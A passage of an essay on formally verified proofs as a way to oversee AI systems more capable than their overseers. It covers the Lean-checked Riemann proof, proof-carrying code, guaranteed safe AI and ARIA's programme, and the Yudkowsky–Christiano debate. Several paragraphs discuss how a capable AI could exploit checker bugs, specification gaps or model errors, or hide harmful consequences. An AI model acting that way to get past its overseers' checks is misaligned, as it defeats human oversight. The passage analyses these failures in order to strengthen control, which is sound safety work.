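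To bound the remainder, Liu's proof uses a large family of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. It passes them through a chain of m operations called theta lifts, and estimates a determinant from above and from below. Let R be a scaled version of the remainder. Let D be the dimension of the whole space of functions and n the dimension of the part that the family fills. Together the two estimates give

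> D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI

where A is a quantity that appears in both estimates, and L and I are error terms. Rearranging gives

> nmR ≤ D(4L + 2I) − (D − n)(A + L)

Since n is at most D and A + L is not negative, the subtracted part cannot increase the right-hand side. Because n is also very close to D, mR is at most about 4L + 2I. The chain has about √x lifts, so dividing by m and undoing the scaling leaves a remainder not much bigger than 1/√x, or x^(−1/2). In this proof, the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis comes from that exponent.

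*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, also describes chains of about √x theta lifts. This begins to answer Buzzard's "why". The kernel checked all of these inequalities, but it would also have accepted the proof if the 1/2 had come from somewhere else. Most of the difficulty is in proving the two estimates, but the outline gives little idea of why they hold.

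Rav's claim that nobody can get from a derivation back to its meaning now looks too pessimistic. Mathematicians, with a lot of help from AI, recovered a strategy from Lean code in about a week. On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom separately released preprints that use the same basic approach to extend the result to further functions. However, the Lean code had named lemmas and a readable edition, unlike the bare string of symbols Rav had in mind. Few people have yet digested any of this. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

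### What a verdict is good for

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof a day after its release, in a statement saying they looked forward to other people explaining its new ideas. They could not have done this if premise 3 of the stage argument, that checking a piece of reasoning requires grasping what coordinates it, were true of formal proofs.

A defender of the premise might say that people who relied on the checker received a verdict and never judged the reasoning. This objection has some merit. Someone who understands the domino argument can answer at once when asked about a 10 × 10 board, while someone who has only the solver's verdict has to run the solver again. Errors are also harder to recover from when people have only a verdict. Mathematicians can often repair a mistake in a proof they understand, as Wiles and Taylor did. But if somebody finds a bug in the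 only checker that accepted a proof, people who know nothing else about the proof can only try another checker.

Still, a bare verdict can be very useful. Many theorems in number theory begin with "assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis". In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller showed that if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a simple procedure can always determine quickly whether a number is prime. Anyone can now drop the assumption without knowing a single idea from the Lean proof, because the conclusion follows by modus ponens. (Mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no such assumption since 2002.)

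Knowing when a theorem applies takes more care. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, also assuming "the generalized Riemann hypothesis", that 1/p takes the full p − 1 digits to repeat for infinitely many primes p. The November theorem about Dirichlet L-functions does not settle this too, because Hooley needed the hypothesis for a different family, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. Liu's and Axiom's extensions cover two special kinds of field, which do not include all of Hooley's.

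In Lean, this mistake would be a type error, and the kernel would catch it. In conversation or in an ordinary paper, only somebody who knows what the two hypotheses mean would notice. The kernel also checks only the applications that people submit. To think of combining Miller's theorem with the new one, or of asking how long 1/p takes to repeat, people need to understand the subject, even if they never learn how the proof works.

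## Accepting only proved outputs from a stronger AI

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a way to accept software from strangers, much as people accept a theorem without understanding its proof. Some AI researchers want to extend this method to the actions of AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

### Proof-carrying code

Running a stranger's program is risky, and searching its machine code for dangerous instructions is slow. George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed giving most of this work to whoever produced the program. In outline, the scheme works like this:

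1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, has a published safety policy.
2. When a program arrives, the host works out a formula from its code. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer sends a formal proof of that formula along with the program.
4. A small checker on the host goes through the proof, and the host runs the program only if the proof passes.

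Suppose the policy lets a program read the bytes of one network message, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and nothing else in memory. The program contains an instruction to read byte i, and an earlier line that skips this instruction unless i is less than n. The formula is then "for all whole numbers i and n, if i < n, then i < n", which is trivial to prove. Without the earlier line, the formula would be "for all whole numbers i and n, i < n", which is false and so can't be proved.

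The host computes the formula from the code that arrived, so if somebody has made the program unsafe, the old proof won't prove the new formula. The host therefore doesn't need to check who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it on the way. The software that the host has to trust can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a later version in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker total fewer than 2,700 lines.

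The checker's result depends only on the code, the policy and the proof. It doesn't matter who or what produced the proof, even if it was an AI system that could out-argue any human. If the checker is sound, it won't accept any proof of a false formula, however capable the producer is.

The producer's ability does matter if the checker has a soundness bug or the policy has a gap, because a more capable producer is better at finding such flaws. The producer also chooses which permitted program to send, and a mail filter that obeys the memory rule can still throw away every message from the user's bank.

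### A counterexample accepted in five minutes

In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Kevin Buzzard recounts applying much the same policy in July 2026 to a mathematical question that Alexander Grothendieck had raised about 60 years earlier. If a finite group has m elements, combining any element with itself m times gives the identity. For example, four quarter turns of a square bring it back to where it started. Schoof (2017), in *Is a finite locally free group scheme killed by its order?*, explains that Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of certain group schemes, which are relatives of groups in algebraic geometry.

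On 11 July Buzzard received a 12-page PDF and a message that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample. He replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Anthropic's model Fable. He looked through it for code that might damage his computer, then compiled it on his laptop. It took him less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it meant there was a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. He had once spent a week working hard on the same question.

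Buzzard had good reason to refuse the PDF. Days earlier, an AI tool had shown that another AI-written document contained a false claim, which he had missed when he read it. His confidence in the Lean file was perhaps slightly premature, since people found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel later that month.

Buzzard still had to read the statement, as an earlier case shows. In May ChatGPT had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and within a week the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a formalization of the argument. The Lean code proved only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Only somebody who read the statements would know that this version left out the hardest part. A complete version, with 1.2 million lines, arrived a month later.

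### From programs to actions

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems, and define "guardrails" that limit what actions can occur. Even an AI system that nobody understands could then be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They call this the only path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that guarantees safety and control. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, much as the law treats new drugs.

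Both also contributed to the most detailed version of the idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task into three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

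Proof-carrying code hardly needs a separate world model, because its policy concerns memory and instructions, and the processor's manual describes how those behave. But a plan for a power grid or a course of medical treatment matters for its effects once people carry it out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, not to the outcomes of those outputs.

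The AI system can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale that puts ordinary tests near the bottom, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read at level 10. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. They therefore reject the idea that an overseer has to follow the reasoning.

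### A self-driving car in three parts

One of their examples is a self-driving car. A much simplified version shows what each part contributes. A car travelling at speed v covers vt metres before its brakes respond, where t is the delay, and then another v²/(2b) metres while it slows down, where b is how strongly it brakes. To stop in time, it needs this much clear road ahead:

> d = vt + v²/(2b)

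At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop.

| Part | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The delay is at most 0.5 seconds, and the brakes achieve at least 8 m/s² | Engineers, using road tests |
| Specification | The car never hits a stationary obstacle | People, including lawmakers |
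| Verifier: finding the proof | An argument that the controller always keeps at least d metres of clear road ahead | An AI system |
| Verifier: checking the proof | Confirmation that each step follows by a rule | A mechanical checker |

Only the last row is the kind of work Lean's kernel does. On a wet road where the brakes achieve 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop, so a car that leaves only 35 metres will crash. The proof is still valid because it assumes a road with better grip.

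Engineers can allow for uncertainty by letting the braking in the model range from 4 to 8 m/s². The proof then has to cover the worst case, so the car has to leave 60 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar method for human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately. The model includes everything a person might do, and the proof has to cover all of it. But if the model allows a pedestrian to appear directly in front of the car, no moving car can meet a specification that forbids hitting people. The engineers have to rule out some behaviour, for instance by assuming a maximum running speed, and the proof then depends on that assumption.

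The specification needs work too, because a car that never moves would satisfy a rule that only forbids collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ranking the rules by priority, which might let a car cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. They also want the car to monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold while it drives, and to switch to a simpler backup system if they don't. The monitor could slow the car down on ice, but only if its designers had included a way to measure grip.

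Uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee, sometimes by an amount that people can calculate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million and 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. Like the surgeon's probabilities in the hospital example, ε has to come from evidence.

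Past evidence about ε may also be misleading when a powerful AI system chooses the plan. A model could be right in 999 of 1,000 ordinary situations and still be wrong about the plan the system selects, because a search for impressive plans that pass the check will tend to find places where the model predicts better results than the plan would produce. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm quite well can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

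### The programme in 2026

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which let an output through only if it comes with the required guarantee.

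ARIA had planned to pay for specialized AI systems that would write the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme therefore moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

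ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead, starting with cybersecurity.

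The new goals are narrower but more achievable. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme had already put verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, on systems such as a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attempts to break in. ARIA still offers money for work on security-critical components, according to its *Funded projects* page. ARIA's programme is due to end in 2027.

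Some of the theory is also meant for physical systems, such as a machine controlled by a neural network. It may be impossible to find an ordinary proof that covers every state the machine could be in, but an AI system can sometimes find a certificate instead, a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. A classic example is a quantity like energy that shrinks at every step, whatever state the machine is in, and is at its minimum only when the machine is at rest. If such a quantity exists, the machine must settle down.

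People still choose what to prove. As AI systems do more of the proving, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit. The programme therefore also funds research on helping people do this, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. This can be slow even in a well-defined industry. One team that wanted to model pharmaceutical supply chains first interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

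### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson doubts that these methods will extend far beyond software. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs. Even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

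Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. The limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are hard to apply, but he expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics, and attackers much more dangerous. This answers the complaint that proofs take too much work, and the proofs about 123 software libraries suggest he was right about that. Dickson's point about data still stands, since an AI can't learn how much grip a road has from mathematics alone.

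A system can be safe even if nobody can prove it safe from a given model of the world. Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems) guarantees a proof from a set of first-order axioms only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying those axioms. A system that is safe in the actual world may be unsafe in another world that fits the model. For example, a car that leaves a 40-metre gap is safe if it only drives on dry roads, but nobody can prove it safe from a model that allows for rain.

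Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex. They reply, among other things, that a model can include its own uncertainty, as in the calculation with ε, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are sound, but a guarantee that included all the uncertainty about human society might be too weak to be useful.

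The most interesting argument that the world can be modelled accurately enough for proofs about an AI's outputs is that AI systems are most dangerous if they can carry out complicated plans reliably. If they can do that, an accurate enough model must be possible. But people also carry out complicated plans, mostly by watching what happens and correcting course, whereas a proof has to cover every way things might go before anyone acts. A dangerous system may also have an excellent model of the world in a form that no overseer can inspect.

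*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) addresses this last problem by proposing AI agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Good predictions alone would not make such a model safe to rely on. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), points out that mistakes can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and can persist when the model updates.

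The case for guaranteed safety is stronger for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. In the DNA example, much depends on the specification. A synthesizer can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and people could prove that it never makes anything on the list, but proving that it never makes anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence does in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares one such demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is still unknown.

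### Whether people can judge the consequences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes a more general objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot inspect a powerful AI system's output and tell whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that people only partly understand. He compares this to showing people in the Middle Ages the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know.

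The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that experience in research and development shows that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could use AI systems to make progress on difficult problems, including AI safety, and reject the work that fails their checks.

Grothendieck's question fits Christiano's view very well, because mathematicians had failed to answer it for 60 years and Buzzard checked the answer in a few minutes. Medieval builders would also do better than Yudkowsky's example suggests, because they could make the air conditioner, switch it on (given a source of power) and feel the cold air without understanding any of the physics.

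They could not discover this way what the coolant does after it leaks. Chemists introduced Freon as a refrigerant around 1930 because, unlike the alternatives, it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Tests confirmed this. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that such gases could destroy the ozone layer. A formal proof from 1930 that Freon was safe would have covered only poisoning and fire, and any checker would have accepted it. Nobody had been trying to hide the ozone problem, but a hostile AI system might try to hide a problem like it.

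The same history also partly supports Christiano. Molina and Rowland, who had not invented Freon, worked out what was wrong with it, and governments phased it out before the damage became irreversible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would have time to notice and correct their mistakes. Christiano's evidence comes mostly from fields where they usually do, and where few authors try to deceive the people checking their work. Yudkowsky worries most about a system whose first serious mistake or deception would leave nobody able to correct it.

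A proof would be most valuable in that situation, because it can rule out a failure before anyone takes the risk. But it can only rule out failures that the specification covers and the world model can represent. Overseers can reduce this problem by asking a stronger AI only for things like counterexamples, translated programs or firewalls, where a formal statement can express most of what they need. They would then have to turn down many useful plans that no one can prove safe, and companies or countries with lower standards could get ahead of them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but calls it "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check any output powerful enough to protect the world from other people's AI systems.
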